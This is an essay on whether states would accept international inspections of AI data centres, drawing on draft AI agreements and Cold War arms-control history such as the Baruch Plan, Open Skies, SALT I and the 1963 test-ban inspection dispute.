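# Political acceptability of international AI inspections: sovereignty, intrusiveness and the lessons of arms control

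## What an inspection is and why states resist it

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to a site on a state's territory to check that the state is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union used such visits to verify their missile treaties of 1987 and 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on them for its safeguards, the checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Researchers who want governments to limit advanced AI have proposed inspecting data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. Since the United States and China lead the field, the proposal raises the practical question of what it would mean for Chinese officials to enter an American AI data centre and for American officials to enter a Chinese one.

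In the simplest version, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras so that a state cannot secretly move chips it has declared. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments granted access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It is a full draft US–Chinese agreement, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Before any training run above a modest size, inspectors from both countries would have to be on site, check the code and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors could withhold approval, so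 an American company would need a Chinese official's signature to train such a model on its own machines, and vice versa.

### What an agreement might limit

Compute is the computing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

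An agreement could cap the size of training runs, restrict stocks of chips, or forbid certain uses of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs. Their draft agreement bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also requires states to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, in a monitored facility. This chip limit helps enforce the ban, because 16 H100s at half their rated speed need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, though only about a week to perform 10^22. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule on uses, which would require developers to test a powerful model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before they deploy it widely.

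The chip threshold determines how many sites a state must open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university or mid-sized firm could afford, so a threshold that low could cover many sites. Baker and colleagues restrict their study to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be practical. Inspectors would then need to visit only a few very large sites, but a state could do more AI work elsewhere without inspection.

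A state that limits its AI development cannot rely on a rival's promise to do the same. If the rival secretly continues, the state loses ground and, as Baker and colleagues point out, may gain little safety, because a dangerous system built abroad can still harm it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Cheating may also be easier to hide than it was with missiles. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips.

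### The ladder of checks

Governments can check a rival's promise in several ways, and the price to the state under scrutiny rises from one to the next.

National technical means are the least intrusive method. They are a state's own satellites, seismographs and other sensors, which it uses to watch another state without that state's help. Arms control treaties from SALT I, the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, to New START in 2010 explicitly authorised them and barred each party from interfering with the other's. The watched state gives up the right to hide from them. That could be a larger concession for AI than it was for missile silos, because Scher, Abecassis and colleagues include cyber and signals capabilities in their definition of national technical means. A government that signed their text would promise not to obstruct some forms of electronic spying, so long as the spying respected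 international law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which uses the same figure, cautions that it rests on a single analysis. Satellite images of a building also do not show what the chips inside are computing.

With declarations, the state itself reports what it has. The 2025 draft would give each party 120 days to hand over a register with the location, type and quantity of all its larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would require an update at least every 90 days. This map of a state's AI industry would have military value because it could serve as a list of targets. One reason the draft gives for concentrating chips in declared facilities is that they are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable.

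Sensors then replace periodic reports with a continuous record. The IAEA operates over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and has placed more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. In a data centre, the equivalents would be tamper-proof cameras and meters for power, heat and network traffic. The host has to accept foreign equipment inside its own building and can no longer rearrange things unseen between visits. Remote video calls are a less intrusive option. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats them as a cheaper but less robust follow-up to in-person inspections, usable only with safeguards against faked footage.

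In routine inspections, foreign officials visit sites that the state has declared, either at agreed intervals or within a quota, the maximum number of inspections a state must accept each year. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft on both sides of the Cold War divide, set its quotas at between 10 and 20 per cent of the number of declared objects, depending on the phase of the treaty, according to Lang (1995) in *Compliance with Disarmament Obligations*. The host gives up its privacy at the declared sites but knows in advance which ones can be inspected. This reliance on declared sites is also the method's weakness. Early IAEA safeguards concentrated on inspecting individual facilities, which contributed to the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. For data centres, *Hardware-Level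 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but such inspection is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. The inspected state gives up control over where the inspectors go and when. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 contains the strongest inspection right in a major treaty, since any party can request an inspection of any facility in any other party, which has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote against it. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (Acts Online) requires the host to let the team into the country as soon as it arrives and to ensure its safe conduct. Lang expected in 1995 that such inspections would become almost automatic, but by June 2026 no party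 had requested one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues modelled their proposed AI challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state would have 24 hours to open the suspected site and would have to accept at most 20 such visits a year. But their draft requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. On this point, the two countries would accept less under the AI proposal than they already do under the convention.

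Resident inspectors are stationed permanently at a site. The 2025 draft provides for continuous verification at every declared cluster, by methods that may include inspectors in person, and for embedded auditors from the United States and China in selected high-risk organisations. The host could never use its machines unobserved. The draft cites two domestic precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each American commercial nuclear plant, and American meat producers cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. These are weak precedents for international inspections, because in both cases a government inspects companies under its own law. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer one. It allowed portal monitoring, a permanent watch over what leaves a factory. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles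 leaving former missile plants, but they could not enter the plants.

How intrusive inspections under an AI agreement would have to be depends partly on technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often stand in for technical methods that do not exist yet. The 2025 draft follows the same logic and requires either inspectors on site or chips switched off until remote monitoring is secure. If that is right, an agreement concluded soon would be among the most intrusive, and waiting for better technology would make inspection easier to accept. The drafters oppose waiting because chips would spread in the meantime and AI might advance beyond what anyone could monitor.

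### Why inspectors need an invitation

No government has a general right to inspect another. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, held in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless a rule permits it. That permission can come from custom or from a treaty. Lang, an Austrian diplomat and international lawyer, found that custom has no rule on most of the questions that verification raises, including whether a state may monitor installations abroad at all. So the right to inspect comes from the text of a treaty, which binds a state because the state agreed to it.

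The main exception is the UN Security Council, which can impose inspections on a state, as it did on Iraq in 1991. China and the United States each have a veto there, so either could block such an order against itself.

Inspections also depend on continued consent. A state that has accepted them in a treaty may withdraw its consent if it believes its supreme interests are at stake, and Lang warned that when one key party leaves a disarmament treaty, most of the others are likely to follow. Governments that stay in a treaty usually keep some control over each visit. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces, the host could shroud sensitive equipment and, under certain conditions, deny access to sensitive points. It could even refuse a challenge inspection of an undeclared area, as long as it gave all reasonable assurance that the area held no weapons covered by the treaty. Negotiations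 over inspection treaties are largely about such exceptions.

### Four grounds for refusal

Some governments object on grounds of sovereignty to the presence of foreign inspectors, whatever the inspectors might see. Better cameras or stricter confidentiality rules do not answer this objection, because it concerns who has authority over the building. Equal duties for both sides may soften it. Lang called verification "a compromise between security perceptions and assertions of sovereignty", and the compromise has differed between types of weapon. Technical studies of AI verification mostly leave sovereignty aside. *How to Catch a GPU* lists this omission among its limitations, conceding that legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions may limit verification before technical constraints do.

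States resist inspections partly because they fear espionage. An inspector who counts chips may also learn how a site is guarded, what its owners can do and where it is vulnerable, so access that proves compliance can weaken the state that grants it. AI adds a risk that missile inspections did not pose, because a spy who copies a model's weights obtains the model itself. The 2025 draft therefore bars inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of the facility. It also allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres, although its drafters admit that other parties may find this unfair. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists American worries about Chinese espionage among the reasons an international AI agency might begin with American allies only.

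Companies own most of the data centres that would be inspected, and their commercial secrets, including training methods, data and customers' data, are valuable to competitors. In past negotiations, according to Baker and colleagues, governments worried less about leaks of trade secrets than about leaks that damaged their security. With AI the two are hard to separate, because the algorithms that give a company its lead are also what a rival government would most like to have. Inspecting only the largest clusters would be a modest remedy, since it would leave most firms alone.

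Finally, a government may refuse inspections because it is breaking the agreement. It will instead cite sovereignty, spying or business confidentiality, in much the same words as an honest government, so other governments have to guess which kind they are dealing with.

A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest governments rarely refuse. Suppose that a government puts the chance that its rival is cheating at 10 per cent, and that a cheat would always turn inspectors away. If honest governments also turn them away six times in ten, a refusal raises the estimate only to about 16 per cent. If honest governments refuse one time in twenty, a refusal raises it to about 69 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for others. Inspection rules can therefore be useful even when inspectors find nothing, provided that innocent states are comfortable enough with the rules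 to accept inspections.

Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could also class refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, and that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal already counts as a sign that something is wrong. Such a rule would take away a cheating government's best excuse, that it is protecting secrets. But an honest government protecting real secrets would face the same penalty, and a government that foresees this may decline to sign.

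## Soviet refusals of inspection, 1946 to 1983

For almost forty years the Soviet Union rejected nearly every proposal to let foreign inspectors examine its weapons. Its diplomats cited sovereignty and fear of espionage, and American officials had to guess whether these were the real reasons. Historians have since read some Soviet cables and memoirs and can compare the public reasons with what Soviet leaders told one another.

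### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for the authority to own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and to license and inspect the rest. The authority would also survey the world's uranium and thorium continuously, with access assured for its staff. Baruch expected ownership to make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

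Baruch also wanted to remove the veto over punishment that the UN Charter gave each of the five permanent members of the Security Council. He argued that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

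Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative at the UN, proposed the reverse order. His draft convention banned atomic weapons at once. It gave states three months to destroy their stocks, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side. Instead of providing for international inspectors, the draft left each state to punish violators within its own borders, as Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, a press report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, described. Gromyko insisted on keeping the veto. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reported that in July he called the importance of inspection "greatly exaggerated" and argued that no inspection could guarantee peace. By March 1947 he had added that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs.

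Gromyko's plan put disarmament before inspection, so the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Baruch's plan put inspection first. The Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage, with no veto to protect it from a majority friendly to Washington. The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

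Soviet leaders privately treated the lack of inspection as a weakness in their public case. Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, reported to Stalin (cover name Druzhkov) that American diplomats and newspapers were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Molotov, the foreign minister, suggested adding special inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, agreed two days later. He said control of a ban on atomic weapons could be constant, but control of reductions in other arms should stop once the reductions were complete, because after that it was "not to our advantage". Later that month he approved two control commissions, one permanent and one temporary, on the understanding that Soviet diplomats would not draw attention to the temporary one's limited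 term.

These cables do not prove that Stalin would have admitted inspectors. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and any serious inspection would have exposed it. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a 2020 essay by the historian David Holloway, quotes Gromyko's judgement, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and did not expect Truman to give up America's. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a control system with periodic inspection of nuclear plants and special investigations of suspected violations. But it still insisted that states outlaw atomic weapons first, and a month earlier Gromyko had again refused unlimited inspection.

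### Control posts and Open Skies

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet government made its most generous offer of the early Cold War. It proposed that international inspectors staff permanent control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where they could see an army massing for a surprise attack. Unusually, it also admitted in the same text that a state could secretly make nuclear weapons beyond the reach of any international control. The inspectors would therefore watch for preparations for war rather than search for bombs. Fixed posts also suited a secretive state, which would always know what the inspectors could see. American officials did not take up the offer. In September Harold Stassen, President Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, placed a reservation on all the positions the United States had taken before that summer's Geneva summit.

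At that summit, on 21 July, Eisenhower had made his own proposal, which became known as Open Skies. The two countries would exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. No inspectors would work on Soviet soil, but the flights could cover the whole country. Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower at Geneva that the idea was an espionage plot. Soviet leaders also argued in public that both countries were so large that either could hide anything it liked from aircraft. The two objections are in tension, since photographs that missed everything important would have been of little use to spies.

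Under equal duties, the Soviet side would have given up far more information than it gained, because anyone could already buy detailed maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, while foreigners could not even visit much of the Soviet Union. The Americans wanted information about Soviet territory enough to take it without permission. Eisenhower had approved the development of the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, before he went to Geneva, and it photographed Soviet territory from July 1956 until a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960.

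### McCloy, Zorin and the weapons that remain

In 1959 Khrushchev's government proposed general disarmament to the UN and described the problem with inspection more candidly than before. Foreign inspectors would need access to military sites, but until disarmament was complete, a rival might use what they learned against the inspected state. The Soviet Union therefore proposed that inspection expand as disarmament progressed, with full access only when no military secrets were left to protect. The test-ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 ran into a similar difficulty over how many inspections the Soviet Union should accept.

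Two years later John McCloy for the United States and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union agreed a joint list of principles for disarmament talks. They published it on 20 September 1961 without a sentence McCloy had wanted, under which inspectors would check the forces a state kept as well as those it destroyed. In a letter replying to McCloy the same day, Zorin wrote that the Soviet Union favoured control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments, which he considered legalised espionage. Stalin had made much the same distinction in his 1946 cable.

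Both positions were reasonable. Suppose a treaty requires each side to cut its missiles from 1,000 to 700. Inspectors who watch a state destroy 300 missiles cannot tell whether 700 remain, because the state may have started with 1,200. To count the rest, they would have to learn where every missile is, and an enemy planning a first strike would want that list. In 1962 the United States proposed a compromise in which each country would divide its territory into zones and open more of them to inspection as disarmament progressed. The Soviet Union would still have had to reveal everything in the first zones while it kept most of its weapons, and the two governments never agreed.

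### Testing the explanations

Observers have suggested that a closed society was hiding its weakness, that Soviet generals feared inspectors would find targets for American bombers, or that the whole argument was a contest for public opinion. The evidence supports each explanation to some degree, but for different proposals and periods.

The Soviet fear of spying was reasonable, because American analysts had the same fear about Soviet inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1951 CIA estimate of what each side would gain from inspecting the other under a proposed census of armed forces. The agency's analysts expected the United States to gain more collateral information, meaning what an inspector learns beyond whether the agreement is being kept, because the Soviet Union was so closed. On atomic research, however, they expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily".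 They recommended limits on inspection to protect American secrets, although they knew that only unrestricted inspection would fully expose Soviet cheating. When the agency reviewed the estimate in 1954, it still saw a grave danger that the Soviet Union would exploit any inspection system. Soviet refusals were therefore weak evidence of bad faith, since the United States would have refused some of the same visits.

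A secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963 supports the explanation about targets. The paper judged that the main Soviet worry was military, because access to Soviet territory might give the United States more targets and improve its ability to destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. The second was a "fundamental objection" to any authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control. This is an American reading of Soviet motives, but the paper was not written for the public, so there was no propaganda reason to describe those motives generously.

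Soviet secrecy also hid weakness, and in the early 1960s this motive was hard to separate from fear of attack. On 21 September 1961, one day after Zorin's letter, an American intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at between 10 and 25. Khrushchev had boasted of a far larger force. Inspectors who counted the retained missiles would have exposed the boast and shown the United States how few places it needed to hit. Democracies have had similar worries. In the early 1930s British ministers opposed inspection of their forces partly because it would have revealed how run down those forces were.

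Eduard Shevardnadze, who became Soviet foreign minister in 1985, gave a less military motive in his memoirs, writing that opposition to inspection was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman read this as a reference to failings that embarrassed Soviet officials, rather than to military weaknesses an enemy could exploit. That motive helps explain why resistance continued after the Soviet Union had built a missile force too large to destroy in a single strike. But Shevardnadze was defending his own policy of opening up, and his remark is better evidence about the 1980s than about Stalin's time.

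Propaganda explains the wording of many inspection offers better than it explains the Soviet refusals. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, was thinking about public opinion as much as Molotov was. In June 1946 Smith (1946) suggested that the United States offer to discuss controls on all weapons if the Soviet Union accepted unhampered inspection of its military establishments and factories. He argued that a refusal would expose Soviet pretensions, but that the United States should make the offer only if it was sincere. Later American negotiators were less scrupulous. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviet side would refuse. Soviet diplomats noticed, and complained after 1946 that the Americans had lost interest in inspection once the Soviet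 Union offered a plan that included it. But each refusal hurt the Soviet Union in public opinion, as Molotov's cable shows, and a government interested only in appearances would probably have accepted more inspections on paper.

The role of sovereignty is harder to test. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which Coe and Vaynman take as a sign that it did not object to inspection on principle or out of unfamiliarity. But the Soviet Union had no secret weapons in Antarctica to protect, and inspectors there would not have been exercising foreign authority on Soviet soil, so even a government that cared only about sovereignty would have accepted.

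Some refusals hid violations. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections, and then ran an enormous secret programme to make the weapons the treaty banned. American suspicions were correct here, though many other refusals had nothing to do with cheating.

### What satellites made possible

In January 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. The plan called for extensive on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union rejected. A senior American official later admitted that checking inventories by inspection "was really no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians". American officials worried that inspectors would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped the warheads get past defences. They concluded that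 a freeze was impossible, because they could not accept inspection of their own production plants and could not verify Soviet compliance without such inspections.

Eight years later the two governments signed SALT I, which included an interim agreement to freeze numbers of strategic missile launchers. Neither side gained a right to inspect. Each would monitor the other with its own satellites, and each promised not to deliberately conceal things in ways that impeded verification. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites made the agreement possible by letting the United States observe enough of the Soviet force to drop its demand for inspectors. Soviet diplomats had also stopped denouncing photography from orbit as espionage in 1963, by which time Soviet satellites were photographing the United States.

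Satellite monitoring may not fully explain why the Soviet Union refused a freeze in 1964 but signed an agreement in 1972. American satellites had been returning film of Soviet territory since 1960, before the freeze failed, though their quality and the Americans' trust in them improved afterwards. The balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 a freeze would have locked in American superiority, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse whatever the inspection terms. By 1972 it had about 1,600 launchers for intercontinental missiles, built or under construction, against 1,054 American ones. That change alone might have led it to sign.

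Satellites, unlike parity, explain why SALT I limited different things from the 1964 plan. That plan would have frozen missiles. SALT I limited silos and submarines instead, because satellites could count those reliably. They could not count the missiles themselves, since a state might keep spares in a warehouse.

Satellites also could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone, and engineers on both sides were learning to put several on one missile, each aimed at a different target. In 1970 the United States offered to ban such missiles if the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused and proposed a ban on making and deploying them that nobody could have checked. The treaty therefore did not limit warheads, and both countries added thousands over the following decade.

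### Observers, seismic stations and mobile missiles

In 1976 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to allow American observers at some of its nuclear explosions. Two years earlier the superpowers had agreed to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet engineers also used nuclear explosives for civil projects, such as stimulating gas fields and moving earth, and a state could have disguised a large weapons test as one of these. The Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes, signed in May 1976, applied the same limit to each civil explosion but allowed groups of explosions with a combined yield of up to 1,500 kilotons. Distant seismographs could not reliably separate the blasts in a group, so when the total exceeded 150 kilotons, observers from the other side had the right to measure the yields on site.

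Accepting these visits was a real concession, but a small one. The host chose the place and date, the site need not be near a weapons plant, and the visitors would measure a single event that the host had announced. The Soviet government could also avoid the visits by keeping its group explosions small. Neither country carried out one large enough to require observers, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

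From 1977 to 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. By July 1980, when they reported to the UN's disarmament committee, they had agreed that any party could request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event, and that the state receiving the request could refuse if it gave its reasons. This was close to the Soviet position in earlier test-ban talks, when Soviet negotiators had argued that compulsory inspection would amount to espionage. The Soviet Union conceded more on equipment, agreeing in principle to ten seismic stations on its territory, which would have been designed to reveal tampering and would have sent the other parties a continuous record. But it wanted the same number on British territory, including Britain's overseas possessions, and Britain objected. The talks lapsed after relations worsened over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan,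 and the Reagan administration did not resume them.

Satellites had helped the two sides avoid the problem of inspections, but medium-range missiles brought it back. The Soviet SS-20, which could reach most of western Europe, had a mobile launcher that could move at night, so satellites could not count it as they counted silos. Coe and Vaynman report that in the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, with almost free access to every site connected with missiles. Soviet officials refused because they expected the inspectors to learn the strengths and weaknesses of all Soviet weapons, including those that no treaty would ban. Coe and Vaynman blame the round's failure on this conflict between access and secrecy. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, including whether to count British and French missiles,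 and the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 when the first new American missiles arrived in West Germany. The two governments had not yet agreed on numbers, so neither had to decide whether it could tolerate the inspections.

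## The 1963 dispute over how many inspections a test ban needed

In the winter of 1962–63 the Soviet Union and the United States both accepted that foreign inspectors could visit Soviet territory every year to check a ban on nuclear tests, but they disagreed about the number of visits. Khrushchev offered three a year and President Kennedy asked for seven. The treaty the two countries signed that summer did not provide for any inspections.

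### Earthquakes and explosions

Underground nuclear explosions and earthquakes both send out waves that seismographs can record thousands of kilometres away. In *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, Richards and Zavales (1996) estimate that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from the first fully contained underground test, which the United States carried out in Nevada in September 1957.

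In 1958 scientists accepted only one way to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so every distant station should first record the ground moving up. An earthquake pushes rock in some directions and pulls it in others, so some stations should first record the ground moving down. The first movement is often too faint to distinguish from background noise, especially when the event is small, so some events each year would remain unidentified. To identify one, a team would have to visit the site and look for radioactive debris, drilling if necessary.

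### From control posts to a quota

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how to detect secret tests. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events as small as one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Soviet scientists thought this network would leave about 20 unexplained events a year, and the Americans thought 100.

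The conference recommended Penney's network but did not settle who would decide on inspections. The Western side wanted every unexplained event to be inspected. The Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

The governments stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a treaty, but new data soon undermined confidence in the network. American seismologists concluded from recordings of explosions in Nevada in October 1958 that the network would identify events reliably only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then calculated that a state could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground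 cavity. This might weaken the signal by a factor of 300, though an official panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, helped present the theory in Geneva. He recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned" that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

In February 1960 the United States stopped asking to inspect every unexplained event and proposed to inspect about 30 per cent of them, which it expected to mean 20 visits to the Soviet Union a year. Soviet negotiators had argued since 1959 that the number should be a political decision, and Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that they offered three inspections in August 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a long series of explosions, and in November its negotiators withdrew the offer, saying that the West wanted to send "NATO spies".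 A panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the research for the series during the pause in testing, which gave American officials a reason to distrust any ban they could not check.

Better seismology meanwhile lowered the number of inspections the United States wanted. Project VELA, a Pentagon research programme that grew out of the dispute, found about 40 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, where earlier estimates had given 100. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) that American negotiators wanted one inspection for every five unexplained events. Under this rule, the 60 events a year that Soviet scientists claimed would require 12 inspections, and 100 events would require 20. By November 1962 Dean was asking for eight to ten, and the United States reduced this to seven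 in February 1963.

### The disputed conversations

On 19 December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He seems to have believed that he was accepting an American figure. Kennedy replied on 28 December that there appeared to have been "some misunderstanding" (Kennedy, 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). Khrushchev thought Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States might accept between two and four. Dean said that he had mentioned only eight to ten.

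Dean later said that he answered "emphatically no" when Kuznetsov first asked whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. At a second meeting, just after the American elections in November, Kuznetsov reminded him that he had spoken earlier of a "small" number. Dean said he had meant nearer eight to ten, and Kuznetsov replied that there could be no agreement. Dean gave this account to defend himself, because Kuznetsov had repeated the claim in Geneva, but he had reported the second meeting to Washington at the time, and a State Department official had attended it. The word "small" may have started the misunderstanding, though after November Kuznetsov had little reason to think it meant three.

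Khrushchev may also have heard the figure from someone else. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, visited Moscow in December 1962, and *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records what he learned there. A Soviet contact named Zhukov claimed that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov added that Soviet leaders felt they had been "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. The evidence is third-hand, and Zhukov had an interest in making Kennedy feel responsible, but it suggests that Khrushchev's belief was sincere, whether or not any American had given him grounds for it.

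Each leader thought the other owed him a concession. Kennedy had halved the American request and expected the Soviet figure to rise in return. Khrushchev had gone from accepting no inspections to accepting three. He told Kennedy on 7 January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and had agreed to it only "for the sake of reaching agreement". That month William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, met Soviet diplomats in New York and pointed out how far the United States had moved. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, replied that the cut proved the earlier American figures had no foundation.

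The two sides also disagreed about unmanned seismic stations, which three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested in September 1962 at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between scientists from both blocs. The stations, which diplomats called black boxes, would stand sealed on Soviet territory and record continuously. The Soviet Union offered three, while the Americans wanted ten and later seven. Kennedy complained that the Soviet sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, where the stations would have been most useful, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. But Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, advised Kennedy that the stations would add relatively little and that Kennedy could accept three or none.

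### What four more inspections would have bought

According to the US State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), Foster expected 40 or 50 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union and thought that American intelligence might explain as many as half. The department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), which contains notes of a meeting with Kennedy, gives Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's figure as about 60.

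Suppose there are 50 unexplained events in a year and one is a secret test. If the Americans pick sites at random and inspectors always recognise a test site, three inspections have a 6 per cent chance of catching the test and seven have a 14 per cent chance. If five of the 50 events are tests, the chance that all three inspections go to earthquakes is 45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48, or about 72 per cent, so the chance of catching at least one test is 28 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for seven inspections, and for a year in which intelligence has explained half of the events.

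| Unexplained events | Inspections | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 6% | 28% |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 55% |
| 25 | 3 | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | 7 | 28% | 84% |

Three inspections among 25 unexplained events would cover 12% of them, almost the same share as seven among 50 (14%). Explaining half of the events by other means would therefore have helped nearly as much as adding the four inspections in dispute.

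In practice, inspectors would choose the most suspicious events, which would raise the odds of detecting a test, though they might still miss the evidence. Foster pointed out that the United States would also have to save one inspection until almost the end of each year, leaving fewer to use before then. Once the quota was used up, the Soviet Union could test without any risk of a visit.

How much these probabilities mattered depended on what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating. Foster's staff thought that it might get away with one or a few small tests, but that the United States would discover any series large enough to be useful. But John McCone, the director of the CIA, thought Soviet engineers could spread a series over several sites and learn something of military value without being detected.

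### What the number hid

Some of Kennedy's advisers would have accepted fewer than seven inspections. McNamara thought six, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test. Foster told McCone six would be acceptable, and Wiesner wrote that the administration had considered falling back to five or six. At the February meeting Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said the Soviets would never go above five. The two governments might therefore have agreed on five, although Wiesner saw no evidence that Khrushchev would accept it.

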